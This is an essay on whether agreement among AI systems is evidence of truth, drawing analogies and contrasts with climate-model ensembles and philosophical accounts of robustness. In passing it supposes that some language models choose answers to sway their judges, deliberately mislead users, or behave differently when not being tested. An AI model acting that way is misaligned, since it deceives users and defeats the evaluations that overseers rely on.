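# Agreement among climate models and agreement among AI systems: where the analogy fails

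## The argument from climate ensembles to AI systems

Climate scientists seldom base a conclusion about the future on one computer model. They give the same task to many models, built by different groups around the world, and tend to trust a finding more when the models agree on it. People who use artificial intelligence now reason in a similar way when they take an answer to be more likely correct because several AI systems give it. The climate practice can be cited to defend this inference, but the defence works only to the extent that AI systems share whatever makes agreement among climate models evidence.

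A typical climate case comes from the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change* (2013) reports results from 25 climate models for RCP6.0, the second highest of four standard paths of greenhouse-gas concentrations. In every model, the average global temperature for 2081–2100 was more than 2°C above the average for 1850–1900. The mean increase was 2.8°C, 36 percent of the models exceeded 3°C, and none exceeded 4°C. The models therefore agreed that warming would exceed 2°C but disagreed about whether it would exceed 3°C. An ensemble agrees on a particular claim, in this sense, when every model's result implies that the claim is true.

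Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, has a mode called Model Council that sends a user's question to three AI models at once. The technology news site CIOL gives versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini as examples. Suppose a user asks whether Norway withdrew a certain medicine from sale in the 1970s, and all three answers are yes. The user has no document to compare the answer with, and nobody else has checked it, so the only evidence available is that the three answers match.

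### Climate models, projections and ensembles

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and ice. The philosopher Wendy Parker describes how the most detailed ones work in *Climate Science* (2024). The program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, each roughly 100 km wide, and stores a few numbers for each box, including temperature, pressure and wind speed in three directions. It then applies the governing equations, which express the physical laws of motion, mass, energy and radiation. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a whole planet, so the program solves them approximately. It computes the state of each box some minutes or hours later from the present state of that box and its neighbours. By repeating this step from each new result, the program can simulate a century.

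Many processes that shape the climate are too small for such a grid to represent directly. A cloud a few kilometres across, for example, fits inside a single box. The program instead uses parameterizations, simplified formulas that estimate, for instance, how much cloud a box contains from its average humidity and temperature. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* that some parameterizations rest on well-established theory, while those for clouds and turbulence remain much less certain. Modelling groups choose different parameterizations, grids and numerical methods, but they draw on the same physics. If 25 models agree, the result probably does not depend on one group's cloud formula, but it could still depend on something that all the groups do.

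For the coming century, these models produce projections, which are forecasts that hold only if stated conditions come about. One such condition is that greenhouse-gas concentrations follow the path called RCP6.0. The models calculate what the climate would be like on that path, but they do not predict how much coal people will burn. Next Tuesday's weather depends on the exact state of the atmosphere today, and small errors in estimating that state grow quickly. A climate projection instead describes the statistics of the weather over decades, and Parker explains that chaos is not necessarily a problem for these. In many cases the main uncertainty is about how to model the processes well enough with the available computing power.

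An ensemble is a set of models that researchers give the same task to compare the results. Most of the ensembles behind IPCC reports come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run a prescribed list of simulations and deposit the output in a shared archive. Katzenberger and colleagues count over 84 models from at least 43 institutions. The models come from groups that had the money, computers and wish to take part, and nobody selected the models to cover the range of reasonable ways to model the climate. Some newer groups run adapted versions of an older model. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity".

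A pollster can calculate a margin of error from a random sample of voters, but no one can do the same from the spread of a CMIP ensemble because, as the IPCC acknowledges, CMIP's organisers did not design it to explore the full range of uncertainty. In the RCP6.0 case, every model exceeded 2°C, yet the IPCC called that outcome only "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66 percent. After considering other evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, its experts judged that the central 90 percent of the model distribution had at least a 66 percent chance of containing the real temperature.

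### Language models and the uses of their agreement

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first. Developers then run the network over an enormous body of text from websites, books and computer code. At each position, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this until the predictions are good.

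During this stage, which developers call pretraining, the network learns the laws of chemistry or the facts of Norwegian drug regulation only so far as they help it predict text. Nobody writes them into the network directly, and it can also learn a mistake that many writers repeat, because that helps it predict text too.

In a second stage, post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They train it on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program makes the highly rated ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores usually come from another network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the score. When the finished model answers a question, the software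 usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Developers often use this randomness to measure agreement by asking a single model the same question many times and keeping the most frequent answer, a technique called self-consistency. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes the degree of agreement as *C* = *n*/*K*, where *K* is the number of runs and *n* is the number that gave the most frequent answer. Forty matching answers in fifty runs give *C* = 0.8. Some systems use *C* as a measure of confidence, for example to decide whether to accept an answer or send the question to a more expensive model. The closest equivalent in climate science is running a single climate model many times from slightly different initial conditions. Researchers do this to study natural variability,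 and all the runs share any flaws in the model.

Polling several different models is closer to a CMIP ensemble. Microsoft (2026) announced a feature, also called Council, in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question, and a third model then summarises where the two reports agree and diverge. In its instructions, Microsoft tells users that they can then choose between the outputs "with higher confidence". *The Star Chamber*, a tool from Mozilla.ai, similarly polls models from several providers on code quality. Companies also use panels of models to grade the work of other AI systems, and Ding observes that these panels rest on the assumption that agreement among judges indicates correctness. In forecasting, a developer can ask several models for the probability of an event and average the replies, and it is natural to trust the average more when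 the replies are close together.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the difficulty of checking AI systems' answers. *UQ* (2025) gave language models unsolved questions. An automated validator passed at least one answer to 144 of them. Human reviewers were able to check the answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to only 10. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the success rate is out of date, but expert reviewers are as scarce as before, and a substitute for them would be valuable.

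There is some evidence that comparing models helps. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to pick the best answer from three openly available models, based partly on how similar the answers were to one another. On small samples from four standard tests, the program scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the best single model and 8.1 points higher than a majority vote, so the majority vote did 3.5 points worse than the best single model. The pattern of agreement held useful information that the majority vote did not use.

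### How climate scientists argue from agreement

Climate scientists treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, looked through six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles whose authors relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results. One example is a 2007 study by Richard Seager and colleagues, which reported that 18 of 19 models projected a drier future for the southwestern United States. The survey was rough, and although it shows that the inference was common, it doesn't show how heavily each article relied on it.

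The best-known statement of this kind is in the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Question 8.1* (2007), on the reliability of climate models. It says that the models still differ considerably over how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas would cause, mostly because of clouds, but describes them as "unanimous in their prediction of substantial climate warming". Before mentioning unanimity, the text gives three reasons for confidence in the models: they rest on established physical laws, they reproduce important features of the present climate, and they reproduce features of past climates. It also says that the size of the projected warming matches independent estimates from observed and past climate changes. The IPCC was offering agreement as one reason among several, and the others would have provided considerable support without it.

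Pirtle and colleagues did not think that climate scientists had justified this inference. They argued that agreement confirms a result only to the extent that the models are independent of one another, and that hardly anyone had examined whether they were. They compared it to looking at one slide through several very similar microscopes, where nobody should be surprised or impressed that the images match. The IPCC has since become more cautious. Its 2021 report marks the places on a map where at least 80 percent of the models agree on the direction of a change and enough of them show a change that stands out from natural variability. Parker notes that the IPCC does not claim any special evidential value for this agreement, although readers often assume it has some.

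### The analogy as an argument

The reasoning that leads from climate models to AI systems has four steps:

1. Agreement among climate models supports some claims about the climate.
2. It does so because of certain features of the models and of the climate itself.
3. Ensembles of AI systems, and the things people ask them about, have the same features.
4. Therefore agreement among AI systems supports claims in the same way.

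Philosophers dispute even premise 1. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker examined several arguments for treating agreement among models as a sign of truth or a reason for confidence, and judged that present-day climate models did not meet their conditions. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that the problem lies less with the models than with the questions asked of them, since agreement is a reliable guide only when the possible answers are mutually exclusive. If Parker is right, climate modeling provides no successful use of agreement to extend to AI.

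Premise 2 requires an account of which features make agreement among climate models trustworthy. An obvious candidate is the governing equations, which are part of what the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd calls the models' causal core and have their own supporting evidence. Learned climate models, which predict the atmosphere from past weather records mainly or wholly without solving governing equations, provide a test. If their agreement turned out to deserve as much trust as that of physics-based models, the equations could not be the whole explanation.

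Most of the differences between climate models and AI systems count against premise 3. Whereas climate models share physical laws, language models share training text and training methods, and their errors tend to coincide. Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, and often train one model on the output of another. Some language models may also choose an answer for its effect on the people judging it, which no climate model can do. The subject matter can also differ. Publishing a forecast does not change the laws that govern the atmosphere, but a widely read forecast that a bank will fail can help cause it to fail.

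If premise 3 is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true of some questions for reasons unrelated to climate science. Researchers can examine this directly on questions with known answers. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. More self-consistent answers were more often correct in every condition, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). When at least 80 percent of the largest model's runs agreed on a science question, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Ding suggests, but did not test, that RLHF may be partly responsible, because it can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. These are 2025 models and newer ones make fewer mistakes, so the error rate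 will not carry over to them.

A comparison across models supports the same conclusion. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models classify what had gone wrong for school students in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the consensus of human raters. That consensus was a slightly imperfect standard, since the two raters had agreed with each other only at about 0.59 before they settled their differences. Still, anyone who judged the models only by their agreement with one another would have overestimated their agreement with the human raters.

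The difficulty of the question also makes a large difference. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions and examined the cases where all eight were the same. On MedQA, a widely used set of medical examination questions, 13.4 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which contains much harder questions for specialists, 79.0 percent were wrong. Someone who hasn't checked the answer to their question, like the one about the Norwegian medicine, usually cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the error rate for questions like theirs.

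## When agreement among models is evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker's doubts about agreement among climate models apply only to what she calls interesting hypotheses. These are claims about the future that scientists consider a research priority and do not already think very likely or very unlikely. The claim that more greenhouse gas will warm the planet is too well established to qualify. An estimate of how much rain one region will lose by the 2080s would qualify.

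Agreement might show that such a claim is probably true, justify a significant increase in confidence in it without making it probable, or make the existing evidence for it more secure. Parker found that climate ensembles did not meet the conditions for any of the three.

### Parker's conditions

The argument that a unanimous answer is probably true starts from a simple fact. If at least one model in an ensemble answers a yes-or-no question correctly, and all the models give the same answer, then that answer is right. So if at least one of the agreeing models is probably right, their shared answer probably is too. Nobody has to know which model is right, and the models do not have to be independent. However, the probability that at least one model is right must be high in the cases where they all agree. An ensemble that usually splits between yes and no will nearly always contain a right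 answer, but this does not show that it is probably right when it is unanimous.

Parker considers two ways of showing that at least one model is probably right. One is to show that the ensemble covers most of the plausible ways of representing the climate, since it would then probably include an adequate one. But CMIP accepts whatever models centres submit. Other ensembles come from running one model many times with different values for its uncertain parameters, so every member has the same basic structure. The other way is to look at the ensemble's track record. Weather forecasters can check each day whether the weather fell within the range of their forecasts. Nobody can do this for the climate of the 2080s, and success in reproducing the twentieth century counts for less because modellers already knew the record when they adjusted their models.

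Evidence can raise confidence in a claim that remains improbable. Bayesian reasoning measures the change with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Agreement therefore justifies a significant increase in confidence only if it is much more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Parker saw no good reason to think this holds for climate ensembles. The models all leave out some processes that might matter and simplify others, often in the same way, so they could agree because they share an error.

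Another argument for increased confidence uses a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each member of a jury has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 65 percent of the time on a jury of three, 75 percent on a jury of eleven, and 98 percent on a jury of 101. Later versions of the theorem allow some correlation between the votes. To apply any version to climate models, scientists would need reason to think that each model is right more often than not about the kind of claim in question, and that the models' errors are not too closely correlated. Parker doubted that scientists had reason to think either.

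Averaging the results of more climate models tends to give an answer closer to the truth if the models are a random sample from a population of possible models whose results scatter around the truth. But modelling centres do not draw their models at random, and if every centre leaves out the same process, the results may scatter around the wrong value.

The argument about security comes from the philosopher Kent Staley. Scientists who say that a result is evidence for a claim rely on assumptions, and their statement is more secure if it would still hold if one of those assumptions were false. *Computer models and the evidence of anthropogenic climate change* (Vezér 2016) gives an example from outside modelling. Weather stations show that the Earth's surface has warmed since the late nineteenth century, and so do shrinking glaciers, rising seas and the heat content of the oceans. If the station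 records were faulty, the glaciers would still be evidence of warming. A second climate model provides this kind of backup only if its result would be evidence by itself and doesn't depend on the same doubtful assumption as the first. Parker thought that scientists mostly did not know whether single results about the distant future met even the first requirement.

Vezér is more favourable to agreement among models, but for a different kind of claim, namely that human activity caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. Modellers can run simulations with and without human influences and compare both with observed temperatures. Many kinds of model, from simple energy-balance calculations to full simulations, match the record better when they include human influences. Here the models agree both with one another and with observations, which do not yet exist for the 2080s.

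### How much several reports add

Dethier replies to Parker with a formula that separates the strength of each report from the connection between the reports. Let *E* be the whole set of reports, *e* any one of them, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ two rival hypotheses. Then

Pr(*E*|*h*₁) / Pr(*E*|*h*₂) = [*S*(*E*,*h*₁) / *S*(*E*,*h*₂)] × the product, over all the reports, of Pr(*e*|*h*₁) / Pr(*e*|*h*₂).

The left side is the likelihood ratio for all the reports together, and the product on the right multiplies the likelihood ratios for the individual reports. *S*(*E*,*h*) is the probability of getting all the reports if *h* is true, divided by what that probability would be if the reports were independent. It is 1 for independent reports and greater than 1 for reports that tend to occur together. The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any evidence.

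Suppose two models each affirm a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. If their answers are independent given whether the claim is true, both models affirm a true claim with probability 0.81 and a false one with probability 0.09, which gives a ratio of 9. Someone who started with even odds should be 75 percent confident after one affirmation and 90 percent confident after two.

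Now suppose the two models always give the same answer. Both affirm a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3, so the ratio is 3, the same as for one model. In the formula, *S* is 0.9/0.81, or 1.11, if the claim is true, and 0.3/0.09, or 3.33, if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives one third, which cancels the second model's contribution. The ratio is still 3 with ten models that always give the same answer.

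Real ensembles probably fall between these cases. The middle column below describes models that all repeat one common answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. The user cannot tell which kind of question they are asking.

| Models that all affirm the claim | Ratio if always independent | Ratio if independent half the time | Ratio if always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
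| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.2 | 3 |

In the middle column, ten unanimous models provide weaker evidence than four. Ten independent models would all be right about a true claim only 35 percent of the time, because at least one would usually get it wrong. Unanimity among ten therefore suggests that they are repeating a common answer.

Dethier derives two conditions that together guarantee that a set of reports supports *h*₁ over *h*₂. The reports must converge, which means that each one is more probable if *h*₁ is true than if *h*₂ is. They must also be weakly varied, which means that *S*(*E*,*h*₂)/*S*(*E*,*h*₁) is smaller than the product of the individual reports' likelihood ratios for *h*₁ over *h*₂. So *h*₂ may better explain why the reports occur together, but not by enough to outweigh the support they individually give *h*₁.

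These are modest demands when *h*₂ is simply the negation of *h*₁. A model fails the first only if a claim is less likely to be true when the model affirms it, as with an AI system that deliberately misleads its users. Dethier argues that omissions and simplifications are a reason to expect a model to be imprecise, but seldom a reason to think that the truth is far from its result. An exception would be if every model left out a process that would add 3°C to the warming, in which case a result of 2°C would point to a true value of about 5°C. Dethier expects climate scientists to notice most errors of this size because they test their models so thoroughly. He adds that when climate models are wrong, they tend to be wrong in different ways, so close agreement is more often evidence for a result than against it.

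Dethier shows how much weak evidence can accumulate by imagining ten models, each only 1.5 times as likely to affirm a claim if it is true as if it is false. He also supposes that the claim's falsity would explain the correlation among the models five times as well as its truth would. Together, the ten affirmations are still 0.2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 12, times as likely if the claim is true, which raises even odds to a probability of more than 90 percent.

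Dethier calls these assumptions too pessimistic if anything, but the result depends heavily on the factor of five. If the ten models always gave the same answer, the factor would be about 38, the joint ratio would be 1.5, and the final probability would be 60 percent. Nobody has measured this factor for the claims Parker had in mind, so she could accept every step of the calculation and still suspend judgement. Dethier replies that a reasonable person may suspend judgement but does not have to.

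Models that always answer alike also satisfy both of his conditions. In the example with ratios of 3, the quantity that has to be smaller than 9 is 3. Their joint report supports the claim, but only as strongly as a single model's report would. A person deciding whether to consult another AI system wants to know how much the extra answer would add. Dethier (2022) also gives a formula for this in *The Unity of Robustness*: the second report's own ratio multiplied by *S*(*E*,*h*₁)/*S*(*E*,*h*₂). For models that always answer alike, this is 3 × 1/3, or 1, so the second report doesn't change the odds.

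### Why agreement cannot choose between overlapping answers

Dethier blames the questions that scientists ask at the research frontier, and he explains why using equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If scientists ask whether it lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the contrast class, the set of rival answers under comparison, contains only yes and no. If they ask which range it lies in, the rivals include 1.0 to 5.0°C, 2.0 to 5.0°C and any number of other overlapping ranges.

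If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives a value between 1.0 and 5.0°C. The models agree on both ranges, but evidence cannot favor each range over the other. The same is true of any claim and a vaguer version of it, because a result that implies "*A*" also implies "*A* or *B*". In the RCP6.0 projections, every model projected warming of more than 2°C, and therefore of more than 1.5°C, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

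If models' estimates of climate sensitivity cluster between 1.5 and 4.5°C, that is clearly some reason to prefer that range to one from −100 to 100°C. Dethier thinks the reason lies in how the results are distributed, which statistical methods can use but a test of agreement ignores. The IPCC did not rely on agreement for climate sensitivity either. In 2013 it gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range, although the models ran from 2.1 to 4.7°C and so did not all fall inside it.

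Scientists can use agreement among results to narrow a quantity to a single range when they know how far each result could be from the truth. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. He knew enough about each method to put limits on its error, so he could check which values fell within the limits of all the results. Climate scientists know much less about the errors of their models.

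Many questions people ask AI systems have overlapping answers. Suppose three systems say that Norway withdrew the medicine because of liver damage. They then also agree that the reason was a side effect, and that it was safety, so the user cannot tell from their agreement how specific an answer to accept. Agreement is more informative about whether Norway withdrew the medicine at all, because the only possible answers are yes and no.

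### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* starts with the experiments that scientists run to confirm a result. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He thought the unusual shape of that pollen might be the cause, so he tried other plants, and their grains moved too. To test whether the motion came from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, he then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and still saw it. Perrin later cited a long series of such experiments as evidence for Einstein's explanation that molecules of the liquid were striking the particles.

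These experiments were far from independent. They used much the same apparatus, and a fault in one would have been a reason to suspect the others. They supported Einstein's explanation because each ruled out a rival that the earlier ones had left standing. For Schupbach, a new detection of a result counts under these conditions:

1. The favoured hypothesis explains the detections so far, but so does a rival.
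2. The two compete, in that accepting one removes the reason to accept the other.
3. The favoured hypothesis would strongly explain a further detection by the new method, and the rival would strongly explain a failure to detect the result.
4. The new method does detect it.

Agreement among models can be evidence against a rival explanation even if their methods are almost identical, as long as the methods differ in a way that bears on that explanation. If none of the differences bears on it, agreement may be of little use even among very different models.

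To prove that such a detection raises the probability of the hypothesis *H*, Schupbach measures how well *H* explains evidence *E* by dividing the difference between Pr(*H*|*E*) and Pr(*H*|not-*E*) by their sum. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and the third condition requires a value close to 1. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects that on this measure *H* must make the new detection almost certain in advance. A modeller could be that sure only if the change to the model already seemed irrelevant, in which case making the change would teach them little. The objection concerns the proof more than the idea behind it, and Lehtinen keeps the elimination of rivals while dropping the requirement of near-certainty.

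Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, regards this explanatory account as the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate. In a conference abstract, *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, he also uses it to explain the value of agreement among models. He gives an example in a 2018 book. Suppose a simulation puts climate sensitivity above 2°C. The real sensitivity may be above 2°C, or the coarse grid may have produced the result. If the result stays the same when the grid boxes are half the size, the second explanation becomes much less likely. Researchers can then replace the parameterization of clouds and see whether the result still holds.

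In practice, CMIP models differ in dozens of ways at once, so a matching result from a second model seldom rules out any particular rival explanation. The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin has made this objection to Winsberg. It suggests that deliberately changing one part of a model may be more informative than comparing models from different centres.

Users of AI systems can ask Schupbach's question without any mathematics. If three systems agree about the Norwegian medicine, one rival explanation is that they all learned the answer from the same mistaken web page. Asking a fourth system trained on the same web would not rule this out, because the mistake would lead it to agree too. An answer drawn only from the Norwegian regulator's archive would test this explanation.

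### Harris's two rooms of witnesses

Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that even Winsberg's simple example fails to meet Schupbach's conditions. Brown saw real particles moving, and Einstein's hypothesis could explain why they moved. A simulation produces a result inside a model, and a fact about the real climate can't explain that result by itself, just as a person's weight doesn't explain the number on a bathroom scale unless the scale works. To explain why two models both put the sensitivity above 2°C, the favoured hypothesis has to include both that the real sensitivity is above 2°C and that the two models are adequate for finding this out, and not just by luck.

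The two simulations represent clouds in incompatible ways, and Harris argues that this leaves no room for both a favoured hypothesis and a rival. She compares the situation to a murder investigation in which at most one person in Room A witnessed the murder, and anyone else can only guess or lie. The first two people questioned both name suspect 1, but the investigator cannot explain this by supposing that both saw the crime. Similarly, a scientist who thinks at most one cloud scheme can be adequate has no favoured hypothesis of the required kind.

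In Room B, either everyone witnessed the murder or nobody did, and all of them are committed to giving the same answer. Once the first person names suspect 1, the rest are certain to do the same, whether or not they saw anything. A scientist who thinks that the two cloud schemes are either both right or both wrong is in a similar position, because no rival hypothesis predicts that the second model will give a different result. Someone who does not know which room this is faces one problem or the other, and Harris concludes that Schupbach's account cannot apply in that case either.

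This last step is less convincing than the others. An investigator who is unsure of the room could take the favoured hypothesis from Room B (they all saw the murder) and the rival from Room A (the first person guessed). A matching second answer would favour the Room B hypothesis, but much of what the investigator learned would be which room it was. Dethier also questions whether at most one of two incompatible models can be adequate. He points out that models with different false assumptions can both be accurate about the same thing, and that Newtonian models of the solar system are accurate for many purposes despite their false assumptions.

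Agreement in Room A is good evidence whether or not the objection to Schupbach succeeds. Suppose the room holds ten people, exactly one of whom is a truthful witness, and the others guess independently among five suspects. When the first person names suspect 1, the likelihood ratio for that suspect's guilt is about 1.6. It rises to 6 if the first five all name suspect 1, and to 46 if the first nine do. If all ten do, suspect 1 is certainly guilty, because the witness must be among them. Harris suggests that agreement among models might work like this, by making it more likely that at least one of the models behind the shared result is adequate.

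That suggestion leads back to Parker's condition for probable truth. The investigator knows that there is a witness in Room A, and scientists would need a comparable reason to think that their ensemble contains an adequate model. Harris accepts that this requires knowing how well the ensemble covers the possible ways of representing the climate. Harris and Frigg (2022), in *Climate models and robustness analysis*, likewise treat the inference from agreement among diverse models as needing justification. Lloyd's account is different because, according to *robustness of climate models* (2023), it is mainly about support for the models and only secondarily about their predictions.

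### What kind of evidence a language model's answer is

The formula for combining reports applies to any kind of evidence. Dethier gives the example of a radar gun that measures a falling object's speed as about 10 metres per second and a mathematical model that gives the same speed. Either result can raise the probability that the object falls at that speed, and he sees no obvious reason why testimony should be different. But using the formula requires numbers, and how to find them depends on whether a language model's answer is more like a derivation, a measurement or a witness's statement.

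Some philosophers regard a simulation as a long derivation from what its builders already knew. Lehtinen points out that deriving a result again from the same assumptions adds nothing, whereas repeating an experiment can. It is more useful to replace an assumption and see whether the result still follows. Ecologists did this with a model of predators and prey, in which a poison that kills both leaves more prey and fewer predators. The original model assumed that prey could not hide, but the result still followed when modellers let them hide, so it did not depend on that assumption. A language model's answer to a factual question comes with no list of premises to vary in this way. If the model writes out a mathematical proof, the user can check the steps, and agreement with other models matters much less.

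The title of a forthcoming chapter, *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, expresses a different view. "Stochastic" means partly random. If forty of fifty runs give the same answer, the model's estimated probability of giving that answer is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.06. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not show whether the answer is true. Dethier describes the same limit in experiments, where repetition reduces random error but an instrument's bias stays the same until someone changes the instrument.

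Researchers can calibrate AI models, as they would a measuring device, by asking several of them questions with known answers and recording how often each affirms true and false claims. This gives estimates of figures like the 0.9 and 0.3 in the example. Researchers also have to record how often the models affirm the same false claims, because separate accuracy scores can't show whether the joint ratio is 9 or 3. Calibration is useful only if the test questions resemble those people will ask, and only if the systems behave the same way when nobody is testing them, a condition that thermometers usually meet but AI systems may not.

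People tend to treat chatbots more like witnesses. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026), a paper on AI systems' statements about their own inner states, uses the distinction between an informant and a mere source. We check whether a source such as a thermometer is calibrated, but with an informant we also ask whether the speaker is sincere and in a position to know. Users treat chatbots as informants when they argue with them, accept their corrections and get annoyed at their evasiveness. Petruzella bases this observation on everyday experience and product design, not a survey, and it does not show that chatbots deserve to be treated as witnesses.

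Philosophers have not settled how to classify the beliefs that people acquire from conversational AI. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both instruments and testimony as models for these beliefs and proposes a separate category of technology-based belief. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also finds problems with treating them as instrument-based beliefs.

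A user can borrow tests from both categories without deciding between them. Calibration is the better guide when there are enough similar questions with known answers, since it does not depend on whether a language model can be sincere. For an isolated question like the one about the Norwegian medicine, there may be no suitable test set. The user can then do what an investigator does with witnesses and find out where each system could have got its answer. None of the three systems observed Norway in the 1970s, so at best they are repeating what somebody wrote. The user should ask each of them for a document and then read it. If all three cite the same encyclopaedia entry, the user has only one source.

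## Shared physical laws as a reason to trust climate models

Climate models also have a common source, because they all apply the same physical laws. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, counts this in their favour. She argues that scientists have good evidence for what the models share, much of it from outside the models, and that agreement among the models can add to that evidence.

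Her main example is a set of 58 simulations of the twentieth century, run with 14 climate models, in the IPCC's 2007 report. The simulations included human influences, such as greenhouse gases and particle pollution, and natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions. The models differed in how they represented clouds and in their assumptions about changes in ozone and land use, but all of them showed warming late in the century. The average of the 58 simulations closely followed the observed temperature, which rose by about 0.8°C over the century.

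Lloyd compares these with 19 simulations, from five models, that included only natural influences. Those simulations also agreed with one another but were too cool to match the record. Someone who looked only at agreement would have had much the same reason to believe either set.

### A dispute among ecologists

The idea behind Lloyd's argument comes from ecology. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) is about populations of plants and animals, which are too complicated to model in full. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Every usable model therefore contains false simplifications, and an ecologist may not know whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in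 different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called such a result a robust theorem.

In one of Levins's examples, three quite different models all implied that species evolve to use a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Levins accepted this result. He did not accept that populations able to grow faster are smaller on average, although two models implied it. In both models, a high growth rate also made a population crash faster whenever the population exceeded the number its surroundings could support. Nobody had intended this effect, and it may not occur in nature. Adding deaths from an outside predator could reverse the result even in the simpler model.

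Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins was proposing to confirm claims about nature without consulting any data. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains their reasoning. Suppose every model in a set implies a result *R*. If scientists know at least one model is true, then *R* is true. If they know all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, the models' agreement is no evidence for *R*. Weisberg adds that modellers compare models because they know all of them are idealized, so agreement seems to help only in a situation they are never in. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

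Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that sorting whole models into true and false makes little sense, because most useful models are partly true and partly false. He divided each model into a core *C*, which all the models share, and a variable part *V*, which differs between models. If *C* implies a result *R* when combined with every admissible alternative for *V*, then *C* implies *R* whichever alternative is correct. If the models cover only some of the alternatives, the conclusion is less certain, but confidence in it can grow as they cover more.

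So far this shows only what follows from the core. To conclude that *R* is true of nature, scientists also need reason to believe the core. Levins expected them to get it from observations, which they use to choose the core and the plausible variable parts, and later to test the predictions. In his reply he therefore concedes that agreement without data confirms nothing about the world, but denies that he ever recommended doing without data. Lloyd thinks the two sides were talking past each other, because Orzack and Sober were asking whether agreement shows that a prediction is true, while Levins was mainly concerned with evidence for the structure of the models.

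### Lloyd's argument step by step

Lloyd applies the same division to climate models. Their causal core is the part that represents how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. Modelling groups write the equations for this in various ways, but all of them include the process. The variable part includes the parameterizations of clouds and of mixing in the ocean. Her argument runs as follows:

1. All the models contain the greenhouse core, and each combines it with different parameterizations and other assumptions.
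2. The core has evidence from outside the models. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Tyndall's laboratory experiments showed that carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb heat radiation, and later experiments support this.
3. The varied assumptions each have some evidence of their own, although scientists do not know which of them is best.
4. All the models produce the same result, the pattern of twentieth-century warming.
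5. Observations show that this pattern really occurred.
6. Scientists therefore have more reason to believe that the models describe the warming adequately, and that greenhouse gases helped to cause it.

The pattern includes where and when the warming happened and how it varied with height. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Climate scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint because it helps them tell one cause from another.

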